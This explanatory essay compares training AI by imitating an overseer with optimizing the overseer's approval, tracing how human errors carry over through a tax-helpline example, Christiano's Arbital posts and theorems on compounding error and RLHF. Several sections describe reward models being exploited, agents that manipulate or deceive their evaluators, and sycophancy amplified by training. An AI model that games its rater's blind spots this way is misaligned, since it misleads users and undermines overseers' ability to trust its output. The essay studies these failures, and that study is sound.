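# How an Overseer's Mistakes Carry Over to AI: Imitation Compared with Approval Optimization

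## Copying the overseer and seeking the overseer's approval

Many tasks that people want AI systems to do have no formula for measuring success. A program can check whether a chess game ended in a win, but nobody has written one that reliably checks whether advice was good. Developers therefore rely on a person, the overseer, who may have tools or assistants. They train the system either on what the overseer does or on what the overseer thinks of the system's work. Overseers make mistakes, and how those mistakes carry over to the AI depends on which kind of training the developers choose.

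Suppose a tax helpline wants a model to take over some of an adviser's work. One way is to have her answer a few thousand callers' questions in writing and train the model to predict her answers from the questions. The model then gives each new caller the answer it predicts she would give. This is imitation (also called behavior cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations), with the adviser as demonstrator. The other way is to have the model draft several answers to each question, have the adviser score them, and train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is approval optimization, with the adviser as evaluator. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

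Let x be a question and a be an answer. Imitation pushes the model's probability of answering a toward p(a | x), the probability that the adviser would give that answer. Approval optimization pushes the model toward the answer that maximizes her rating, r(x, a). Imitation therefore copies her answers regardless of their quality, while approval optimization can favor an answer she would never have written.

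The adviser cannot score millions of drafts, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on the scores she did give. It predicts how she would rate new drafts and replaces her as evaluator, with her mistakes and some of its own. How much those mistakes matter depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes toward higher-rated outputs. Picking the better of two drafts applies much less pressure than a long training run that reinforces every gain in the score.

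### Errors of doing and errors of judging

Sometimes the adviser types 2,100 when she means 1,200. This error is random because it does not depend on any feature of the question or the answer, and she would usually catch it on a second look. She also applies last year's threshold whenever a caller asks about a home office. This error is systematic because it recurs whenever a particular feature is present. If she rereads her answer and finds nothing wrong because she believes the old threshold is in force, the systematic error is also a blind spot. More time will not remove it, but a colleague or an up-to-date handbook might.

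When she grades, she can approve a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Suppose she trusts any answer that cites a section of the tax code and never looks the section up. A model in training can then raise its scores by citing sections, real or invented. A false positive that the model can learn to trigger is an exploitable error. It creates an approval gap, which is the difference between the quality she perceives and the quality someone would measure against a trusted answer.

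Answering and grading are different tasks, so the overseer has a different error rate for each, and the two schemes don't inherit the same one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a small example. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split hard questions into easier ones, first gave its participants tasks such as listing all the nouns in a sentence. It later asked them instead whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the same question. Someone listing nouns can overlook one, while someone comparing answers can prefer the worse of the two they were given.

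Psychologists have found that the same people can behave differently when they produce arguments and when they judge them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had participants argue for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate what they took to be other people's arguments. In one trial, the argument was secretly the participant's own. About half of the participants noticed. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second. Business Insider reports that their accuracy rose from 41 percent when they first answered to 62 percent when they judged, and from 43 to 64 percent in the repeat. These numbers call for some caution because, as Discover pointed out, the analysis left out the people who noticed the trick, who tended to have done well on the logic tests. Part of the effect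 may therefore come from participants who were not paying much attention. The gain is still large, but more than a third of these participants were wrong even when judging.

Judging also brings in errors that have no counterpart in doing. The annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) scored the outputs of language models overall and also marked specific kinds of error. Refusals to answer weighed most heavily on the overall score. Factual errors and inconsistencies counted too, but far less. The researchers then slipped in answers that the same model had written to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it should be no less fluent or factual than any other, and yet the annotators' marks on criteria like these shifted as well. Having decided that a response was bad, they apparently expected to find more wrong with it. Someone who would never write down a false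 figure may, as a grader, let one pass in an answer that is otherwise pleasing. (Precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable annotators could reduce the problem, in the researchers' view, though only partly.)

An overseer can rank every option correctly and still lead an AI to choose badly. Suppose an AI must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1 percent chance of collapse and believes that its overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. The overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. The expected rating is then 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying put, so the AI drives. The overseer would never have crossed a bridge he knew to be unsafe. His mistake is giving a fatal collapse the same 0 as needless caution.

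### Where the comparison comes from

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked through both schemes, copying the overseer and seeking the overseer's approval, in a series of posts in the 2010s, many of which are on the website Arbital. *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, defines the approval scheme using an overseer named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

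Christiano liked this scheme partly because Hugh's rating is mostly hypothetical, so it can reflect more time, more assistants and more hindsight than Hugh would have if he had to make each decision himself. He also thought the scheme would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes lackadaisical and somebody soon notices, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal of its own has a motive to hide the problem. The scheme limits Arthur's performance, however, because he acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, for example, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano also recognized that Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find that action and take it. He suggested having Hugh's approval govern the steps of Arthur's reasoning too, so that Arthur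 would never go looking for such actions.

Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses Abram Demski's version of that remedy in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has reason to deceive or manipulate the human. If the human as he is now could evaluate the agent's plans, a plan to brainwash him would score badly. But no person can inspect billions of plans, so a learned substitute has to do it. Byrnes asks, without offering a solution, what happens when the substitute's evaluations differ from the truth.

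Imitation looks safer at first because what Christiano called a copycat, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not carry out an elaborate scheme to seize power unless the user would. Humans are bad at many tasks, but Christiano did not think this was a fatal problem, because the AI could imitate a human who works with AI help. He was worried about a learner that cannot copy its demonstrator exactly.

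His example is a person who stacks blocks. She succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot that is to imitate her can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds, or it can knock the pile over just as she does. It matches her 5 percent of the time if it always knocks the pile over, but never if it always stacks slowly, because she never stacks slowly. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, ranks the two behaviors the same way. Taken from the robot's distribution to hers, it is ln 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly. The robot therefore imitates her best by failing every time, even though she fails only occasionally.

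A measure that counts slow stacking as close to fast stacking could fix this case. Such a measure is easy enough to define for blocks, but nobody has one that good for written answers. There, a judge can provide the missing information by saying which of two attempts is better. Christiano's own fallback was to maximize an objective, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior.

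Even where copying works, it copies everything. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a well-known imitation method by Abbeel and Ng, which never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that its linear measurements can pick up. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano described a limit shared by copying and approval-seeking, which is that the AI has only as much foresight as its user, and he thought this was partly why both are robust. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough for an AI to work out that its user would neither commit nor approve of the user's own murder.

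In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano considered approval better suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation better suited to very powerful ones, which can copy a human successfully. Real systems have uneven abilities, and may be able to manipulate a user whom they cannot yet imitate. He therefore proposed a compromise in which the human demonstrates the task in a way that the AI can copy. A second AI tries to tell their work apart, the human tries to pass for the AI while still doing the task, and the AI tries to pass for the human.

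### The move from imitation to approval

The choice between imitation and approval became practical in iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for overseeing AI on questions too hard for one person. A human answers with the help of many copies of the current model, developers train a new model on the result, and the cycle repeats. The training step can use either the assisted human's answers or their ratings. In March 2019 Ought, which was testing related ideas with human participants, switched from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of answers. Ought gave four reasons. Evaluation can make use of experts who already produce good answers. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. Breaking down tasks took enormous trees of subquestions, and the obvious shortcuts were already close to evaluation. Finally, as in the blocks example, an imitator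 that can't copy a demonstration exactly can't learn from it which deviations are worse.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, asked Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, about the change by email and later summarized their thinking. By his account, Christiano mainly worried that the assisted human would outgrow what the model in training could represent, and that the closest available copy might then be poor. Saunders thought the approval version could also be safe but had not yet given a full argument for why it would not fail. He found it easier to test with people, though he leaned toward using imitation where possible. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, but got no reply on that point. The case for the change rested mostly on what a limited learner can copy and what researchers could test,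 and did not establish that mistakes in judging actions do less harm than mistakes in performing them.

Wei Dai himself had the opposite worry. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019; the username is Saunders's) describes the standard reinforcement learning step, which samples an answer X, obtains its rating r(X), and adjusts the model along r(X) · ∇ log p(X). This makes X more likely in proportion to its rating. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked what happens if the evaluator has a flaw and training goes on for a long time. Sooner or later the model samples an answer that triggers the flaw. The high rating makes the model give that answer more often, and each repetition makes it more likely still.

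Saunders agreed but thought imitation had the same problem, because a demonstrator who is free to do anything might also search through many answers for the one that rates highest. Wei Dai and another commenter, Rohin Shah, doubted that this still counted as imitation. If the demonstrator searches only a little, out of caution, a faithful copy should do the same.

Christiano later argued that the overseer's weaknesses need repair whether an AI imitates the overseer or seeks the overseer's approval. A search for the highest-rated action will tend to find actions that the overseer judges unreasonably. But such a search is also a good algorithm, and he expected that a competitive AI would have to run it at some point, however its developers trained it. Inputs that make a human behave badly would also make a competent imitator behave badly. He hoped to remove these vulnerabilities step by step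 by having the overseer handle risky material in small pieces. A reasonable reply is that a human who searches can see the situation and stop early, while a training algorithm follows limits that its designers fixed in advance.

Opinion since then has mostly held that imitation gives a model less reason to exploit its overseer. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a system's incentive to exploit the models that help train it as high under reinforcement learning on a reward model and low under imitation. It rates the ability to do so as medium in both, though all these ratings are judgments rather than measurements. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) goes further and rebuts six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. But an imitator that poses no threat to humanity can still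 repeat its overseer's mistakes, such as giving every caller last year's threshold.

### Detecting, bounding and correcting an error

For the helpline, the choice between the schemes depends on three practical questions. Can anyone detect the error, and does detecting it take more than a second look by the person who made it? Is there a bound on how much worse than the overseer the AI can become? Theorists have proved bounds for both schemes, but these depend heavily on their assumptions. And if the overseer gets more time, better tools or a corrected handbook, does the error also disappear from the AI, or does removing it require new training?

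Deployed models are hard to use as evidence here, because most current language models have gone through both kinds of training. They learn to predict text that people wrote, then to imitate example answers, and then to raise the ratings that people, reward models or automatic checkers give them. The two schemes also overlap. If the helpline keeps only the adviser's written answers that her supervisor liked, a model that imitates them also takes on some of the supervisor's errors of judgment. Gwern's *‘imitation learning’ directory* lists a 2025 paper by Qin and Springenberg titled "Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data Is Reinforcement Learning".

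When the finished model cites a section of the tax code that does not exist, the answer alone seldom shows why. The demonstrators may have cited from memory and got it wrong, or the graders may have liked citations and never looked them up. To tell which, a researcher needs the training records or an experiment in which someone introduced the error on purpose.

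## What theory says about errors under imitation

A model that imitates the tax adviser can do worse than she does, because it copies her imperfectly. Under some conditions it can also do better. Theorists measure the shortfall as regret:

regret = J(expert) − J(learner)

Here J(expert) is the demonstrator's average score on the task, and J(learner) is the average score of the model that learned from her. Researchers in this literature usually call the demonstrator the "expert", but she need not be skilled. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write that their expert is an arbitrary policy (a rule for choosing actions) and "is not assumed to be optimal".

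If the adviser answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a theorem limits the regret to 2 points, the model answers at least 68 percent correctly. If she answers only 40 percent correctly, the guarantee drops to 38 percent. Her habit of applying last year's threshold to home offices has already lowered J(expert), so reproducing the habit perfectly adds no regret. The bounds do have the advantage of holding for any scoring rule within a fixed range, including rules that nobody knows how to write down.

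### Compounding error

If the model answers one question and stops, its regret is easy to bound. If it disagrees with the adviser on 1 percent of questions and each question is worth one point, it loses at most one point per hundred questions. Regret is harder to bound when each action affects the situations that follow, as in driving, in a long conversation, or in writing, where a language model chooses each word based on the words it has already written. The model learns from situations that the demonstrator encountered. When it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation she never encountered, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, a problem called compounding error.

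Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic bound in 2010. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability, across the situations that the demonstrator gets into, that the learner picks a different action from hers. Then

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because a mistake can ruin up to T steps.

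In the worst case the regret really does grow this fast. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. During training it sees the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it sees its own previous prediction, and the expected number of mistakes is

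T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε at 1 percent, this comes to about half a mistake in a sequence of 10 items and about 29 in a sequence of 100, so a sequence ten times as long has more than fifty times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers first train a model on the expert's demonstrations. Then they let the model perform the task and ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached. They add her answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. At the helpline, the model would hold practice conversations, and the adviser would read the transcripts and write what she would have said at each turn.

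This procedure guarantees a regret of roughly uTε at most. Here ε is now the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that a single wrong action can lower the score if the expert takes over right afterwards. The bound comes from considering runs in which the learner handles the first few steps and the expert handles the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the score only if the learner would act differently from the expert at that step, and then lowers it by at most u. Going from an all-expert run to an all-learner run takes T such moves.

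So the method works well only when mistakes can be corrected. If the expert can steer the car back onto the road within a few steps, u is a small constant and the regret grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. An adviser can correct a wrong form in her next message, but she may not be able to undo a tax return that the caller has already filed.

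Recoverability depends on the overseer as well as on the task. Under DAgger, she has to say what to do in situations she would normally avoid, and she may handle them badly. Her mistakes there barely affect J(expert), because she is rarely in those situations herself, but they make u larger. A demonstrator who performs well only because she avoids difficult situations may therefore be a poor source of corrections. Still, in DAgger's first tests, Ross and colleagues used it to train programs to steer a kart in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and it beat the earlier methods at both.

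### Fitting the whole demonstration

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the quadratic bound's dependence on task length comes from how one measures the learner's errors during training. For more than a decade, theorists had taken the bound as evidence that plain imitation is a poor choice for long tasks. The older analysis counts the steps at which the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. Developers of language models generally use the logarithmic loss, which gives a penalty of log(1/p) when the model assigned probability p to the demonstrator's action. The sum of these penalties over a demonstration measures how improbable the whole demonstration is under the model, so minimizing it fits the model to whole demonstrations rather than to separate steps.

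The proof is simplest for a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let R be the largest total score that anyone can earn on the task. The learner's regret is at most R times the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during the run. It makes no difference whether one follows the expert's run or the learner's to find this probability, because the two runs are alike up to the first disagreement. That removes the step in the older argument where errors multiplied. Training on the logarithmic loss makes the probability small, and the result is

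J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The length of the task has disappeared from the formula. Take a task worth one point in total, a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5 percent chance of failure. The regret is at most 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points if the score is a success rate, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. If every step can earn a point of its own, R equals T and the regret grows in proportion to length, which is still much better than quadratically. (Ross and Bagnell's theorem remains true. It only requires the model to match the demonstrator on most individual steps, and the newer bound relies on something stronger.)

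Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated stick figure that learns to walk and on the Atari game Beamrider. In both, the imitator's regret hardly changed as they made the task longer. It grew in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where a longer sequence also requires a more complicated expert.

They also proved that asking the expert for labels, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this bound in general. It can still help when a model uses separate parameters for each step, though practical systems almost never do. It can also help when the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but the later corrections are easy to learn, because a learner that can ask for labels may get the first move wrong and then recover.

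The guarantee requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the overseer's behavior exactly, and that she be deterministic, which real people are not. If she sometimes acts at random, the leading term of the bound becomes proportional to √(σ²·log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the final score depends on her random choices. Halving the regret then takes about four times as many demonstrations, instead of twice as many. If every step earns its own point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. No algorithm avoids this in the worst case, even if it can ask her questions. Her random slips thus increase the number of demonstrations needed, even if the developers only want a model as good as she is.

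### Robots and continuous actions

Words and chess moves are discrete, so a model can reproduce them exactly. A motor command is a real number, and a learner that estimates it will nearly always be slightly off. The bounds for discrete actions don't apply here because they are based on exact matches.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied a seemingly easy case in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast. They constructed problems of this kind in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

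In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert badly. Any attempt to match the demonstrations destabilizes one of the systems, where the learner's small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing started out worse than the trained imitators but ended up better than all of them.

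One way to limit compounding errors is action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions at a time without observing the results in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents exponential growth in errors if the system is stable on its own. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proposes a different explanation for part of the benefit. It writes the general bound as C(H)·ε, where C(H) is how fast errors compound over a task of length H, and gives a case in which they compound as 2^H. Predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces the compounding, and a policy that acts on delayed information gets the same reduction as one that acts in chunks.

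If the system is unstable without the expert's control, no algorithm can learn to control it reliably from ordinary recordings of the expert. An expert who never goes wrong doesn't show how to recover. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions as she performs them, so that the data include her recoveries from small disturbances. They proved that this is enough for reliable learning, without the repeated queries to the expert that DAgger requires.

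### When the model cannot match its demonstrator

Christiano's block-stacking robot failed because it could not move as fast as the person it was copying. It was misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters could reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. A small model that imitates a large one is often misspecified too, as is any model that lacks information the demonstrator had.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how much harm this does. They compare the trained model with the best model available, which is the one whose behavior is closest to the demonstrator's:

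(trained model's distance)² ≤ C · (best model's distance)² + sampling error.

The distance here is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, applied to whole sequences. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the first term. An ideal training method would keep C at a small constant, but with the usual logarithmic loss, C grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, even for well-behaved models. For example, if the best available model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, ordinary training on texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce a model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1.

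In the worst case, C is infinite. That can happen when the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator sometimes does, because the logarithmic loss is then infinite.

The demonstrations do contain enough information to avoid the growth, and Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that uses it, but the method is impractical to compute. They also found a way to modify the usual loss so that C grows only about in proportion to length. No loss that adds up separate penalties for each token can do much better than this, and that includes the losses used in methods that query the expert. For one simple family of language models, they proved that no efficient algorithm of any kind can improve on it substantially, under a standard assumption from cryptography. (It can improve somewhat. For models with only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide C by any fixed constant.)

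An experiment from October 2025 suggests that misspecification may be the main reason why long tasks go wrong. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained imitators to control simulated walking robots and varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps. The expert had access to the robot's complete state, but the imitator had only the last three observations, so it could not always tell what the expert would do. The shortfall of plain imitators grew strongly with task length, while that of imitators trained with DAgger grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the imitators could match their experts. Together, these results fit the theory, which predicts that the shortfall grows with length when the imitator cannot match the expert, but not when it can. The two papers used different setups, however, so the comparison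 is only suggestive.

For the helpline, this means checking what information the adviser has that the model lacks. If she has the caller's file open and the model gets only the question, some of her answers will look random given only the question, and ten times as many demonstrations will not fix that. Simpler demonstrations, which Wei Dai suggested for iterated amplification, might help, and a second experiment by Song and colleagues gives the idea some support. They added random noise to the movements of a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. The best expert to copy had trained under stronger noise than the imitator would face, rather than under the same noise. The gain was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. The likely reason is that heavy noise produces an expert that acts similarly in similar situations, which makes it easier to predict from partial information.

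### Doing better than the demonstrator

All these bounds limit how much worse the model can do than the person it copies. The model can also do better than that person, depending on how the developers turn its predictions into answers.

A trained language model gives each possible answer a probability. Developers can sample from these probabilities, so that an answer with probability 0.2 comes up 20 percent of the time, or they can always take the most likely answer. A setting called temperature covers the range between the two. Temperature 1 is ordinary sampling, and lower temperatures favor the most likely answers more strongly.

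Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyzed both ways of choosing. They assume unlimited data, a model that can fit any distribution, and a group of experts who are all equally likely to have answered any given question. Their first proposition is that a model that samples never beats the best expert. The model learns the average of the experts' answer distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. With only one expert, the model's expected score equals hers.

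According to the second proposition, sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most likely answer does. Taking the most likely answer amounts to a plurality vote among the experts, which can be right even when many of them are wrong.

The third proposition applies the idea to one person who makes random errors. With probability ρ she picks an answer uniformly at random, and otherwise she gives the best one. If there are four options and ρ is 0.8, she gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, since a random pick is sometimes right, and each of the three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. A model trained to imitate her is also right 40 percent of the time if it samples its answers, but it is right every time if it always gives the most likely answer.

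Real people make both scattered slips and consistent errors. Suppose the adviser answers 70 percent of questions correctly and makes scattered slips, such as a transposed digit or a misread date, on another 20 percent. The remaining 10 percent are all about home offices, and she gets every one wrong in the same way because a fixed misconception leads her to apply last year's threshold. On the other 90 percent of questions, she is right about 78 percent of the time (70 out of 90), and her slips are spread over many different wrong answers.

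A model that samples its answers makes the same kinds of errors as the adviser, at the same rates. It is right 70 percent of the time, slips 20 percent of the time and applies the old threshold the other 10 percent. A model that takes the most likely answer is right on every question outside home offices, because the right answer to each is far more common than any particular slip. On home offices, the most likely answer is the old threshold, so the model repeats the adviser's misconception every time. Its accuracy is 90 percent, 20 points higher than the adviser's, but she would not notice any of its remaining errors on review.

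More demonstrations from the same adviser would not change the 90 percent. Demonstrations from her colleagues might, if they have read the new handbook. But Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that people who are not experts on a subject often share misconceptions about it. If six of the helpline's ten advisers use the old threshold and all ten answer the same number of questions, a model that samples its answers is wrong on 60 percent of home-office questions, and one that takes the most likely answer is wrong on all of them. Taking the most likely answer removes errors that differ from one demonstrator to another, but when most demonstrators make the same error, the model always makes it too.

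The same thing can happen with a single adviser. If she remembers the new threshold in four out of ten answers about home offices, a model that copies her perfectly and then gives the most likely answer never gets it right. Such a model can therefore be less accurate than she is on some questions and much more accurate on others.

There is a way around shared misconceptions, and it works even for a model that samples. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. Write r_a and r_b for the scores that two experts, a and b, would get on a question, and g_a and g_b for the probabilities that the recorded answer came from each. The model can beat both experts only if

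average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0.

In other words, each expert must tend to answer the questions she is better at. Suppose one adviser gets 90 percent of home-office questions right and 50 percent of pension questions, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. If the two kinds of question are equally common, each adviser would be right 70 percent of the time on the whole mix. If they share all the work equally, a model that samples is right 70 percent of the time too. If the helpline instead routes 80 percent of the calls in each specialty to the adviser who is better at them, the model is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent of the time, even though neither adviser has improved.

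Both papers also report experiments, with chess games and with an invented knowledge graph. These propositions treat each answer as a single choice, which leaves out a complication with free-text answers. Language models generate one token at a time, and people can word a correct answer in dozens of ways. The most likely wording may therefore not express the most likely answer, particularly if the misconception has a stock phrase and the truth does not.

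### Slips in long demonstrations

The 90 percent in the helpline example also depends on the questions being independent of each other. In a long task, a slip at one step changes every later step. If a demonstrator has a 5 percent chance of slipping at each step, only about 0.6 percent of her 100-step demonstrations contain no slip. The data therefore contain very few examples of the later steps as they look when nothing has gone wrong.

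*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes imitation of a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution. The paper measures regret against the clean policy, which is how the demonstrator would act without mistakes. This target is harder to match than the demonstrator's actual behavior, but more useful to anyone worried about the overseer's mistakes.

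A learner that has only recorded demonstrations may need a number of them that grows as (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the fraction of steps at which the demonstrator slips and H is the length of the task. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. With slips at 5 percent of steps, the factor is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and more than 31,000 for one of 200. If the learner can instead perform the task itself and ask the demonstrator what she would do at each step, as in DAgger, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the task's length. Her answers still contain slips, but they no longer send the rest of the run off course, because the learner is performing the task.

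Sriraman and colleagues tried this on a small model that learns to add 31 numbers step by step and report the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 20 percent chance of error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was noise. A model that imitated the teacher's recorded solutions learned nothing, even from more than a million of them. A model that always took its own most likely next step, and asked the noisy teacher for a label at each one, reached perfect accuracy. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the teacher wrote so randomly that it never got an answer right, but one version of the method still taught a smaller model to solve some of them. Although Foster and colleagues had proved that asking the expert questions brings no general advantage when the goal is to match her, it can bring a very large one when the goal is to do better than she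 does.

However, the learner usually does not know how the demonstrator's noise is distributed. Sriraman and colleagues proved that it can do without this knowledge if the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is spread out. If slips happen at a rate of at most α and no single wrong action accounts for more than a share ρ of them, the learner needs α(1 + ρ) < 1. This is equivalent to 1 − α > αρ, which means that the right action stays more common than any particular wrong one. The same condition made the most likely answer correct on 90 percent of the adviser's questions.

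Identifying the clean policy can be impossible without some assumption about the noise. For example, the adviser applies the old threshold to every home-office question, so her demonstrations look exactly as they would if that threshold were still in force. No method that learns only from what she does can determine whether the threshold has changed.

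## What theory says about errors under approval optimization

If the adviser grades drafts instead of writing answers, the model no longer picks up her errors at the rate she makes them. Whether an error becomes more common or disappears depends on how she rates answers containing it compared with the other answers the model might give.

### How ratings change the model's answers

Developers usually reward the model for high ratings and penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. Write p₀(a | x) for the starting model's probability of giving answer a to question x, and r(x, a) for the rating. The aim is to find the probabilities p that maximize

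average rating − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL is the same measure of how far two distributions differ as in Christiano's block-stacking example, and β is the optimization pressure. The larger β is, the less the penalty counts. The solution is

p_β(a | x) = p₀(a | x) · e^(β·r(x, a)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Solving this formula for the rating gives r = (1/β) · [log(p_β/p₀) + log Z], and substituting that into the objective turns it into

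(1/β) · [log Z − KL(p ‖ p_β)].

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so p_β is the best choice. Real training algorithms only approximate it. (The formula also describes training without a penalty if each update multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to a small multiple of its rating. β then grows with the number of updates.)

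Suppose the starting model answers a tax question correctly 70 percent of the time, and the adviser rates those answers 1. Another 28 percent of its answers are visibly wrong, and she rates them 0. The last 2 percent are wrong but convincing, perhaps because they cite an impressive-sounding section of the tax code that doesn't apply, and she rates them 1.5.

| β | Right | Visibly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Average rating |
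|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 5% | 7% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 74% | under 1% | 26% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 19% | under 1% | 81% | 1.40 |

At β = 2, the training looks like a success because most of the visible errors are gone and convincing errors are still uncommon. At β = 10, four in five answers are wrong. The average rating rises throughout, so the adviser can't see the problem from her own scores.

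As β rises, an answer's share changes at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its rating and the current average rating. Right answers, which are rated 1, therefore become more common only while the average is below 1. Their share peaks at 88.5 percent when β is about 2.2 and the average reaches 1. After that, the adviser's rating of a right answer is below average, so training makes right answers rarer. By β = 5.4, the model is right 70 percent of the time, the same as before training.

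Suppose instead that the convincing errors get the same rating as right answers, 1. Training multiplies both by the same factor, so there are always 2 convincing errors for every 70 right answers. As the visible errors disappear, the share of convincing errors rises no higher than 2/72, or 2.8 percent. The damage is therefore limited when no wrong answer is rated above the right ones, but the limit can be high. If the starting model answers a hard question correctly 5 percent of the time and gives a convincing wrong answer 10 percent of the time, training with tied ratings leaves it wrong two times out of three.

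If a wrong answer rates even slightly higher than the right ones, there is no such bound, and the size of the advantage only determines how much pressure it takes for the error to become dominant. With an advantage of 0.5, convincing errors become as common as right answers at a β of about 7, and with an advantage of 0.01, at about 355. Making the error rarer helps surprisingly little. If it came up once in a million answers instead of once in fifty, a β of 27 would be enough to make it as common as right answers at the 0.5 advantage, although a real training run would first have to sample it.

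Pass/fail checkers often produce ties, since a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a right one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on leaky tests with training on repaired ones. The leak inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on tasks outside the training set the difference in performance stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before this training, so the tests had rewarded errors that were already there. This matches the formula, which multiplies existing probabilities and so cannot introduce an output whose probability was zero.

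### From a rater's bias to the model's behavior

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their first theorem applies to any feature of an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. Then

frequency after training − frequency before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

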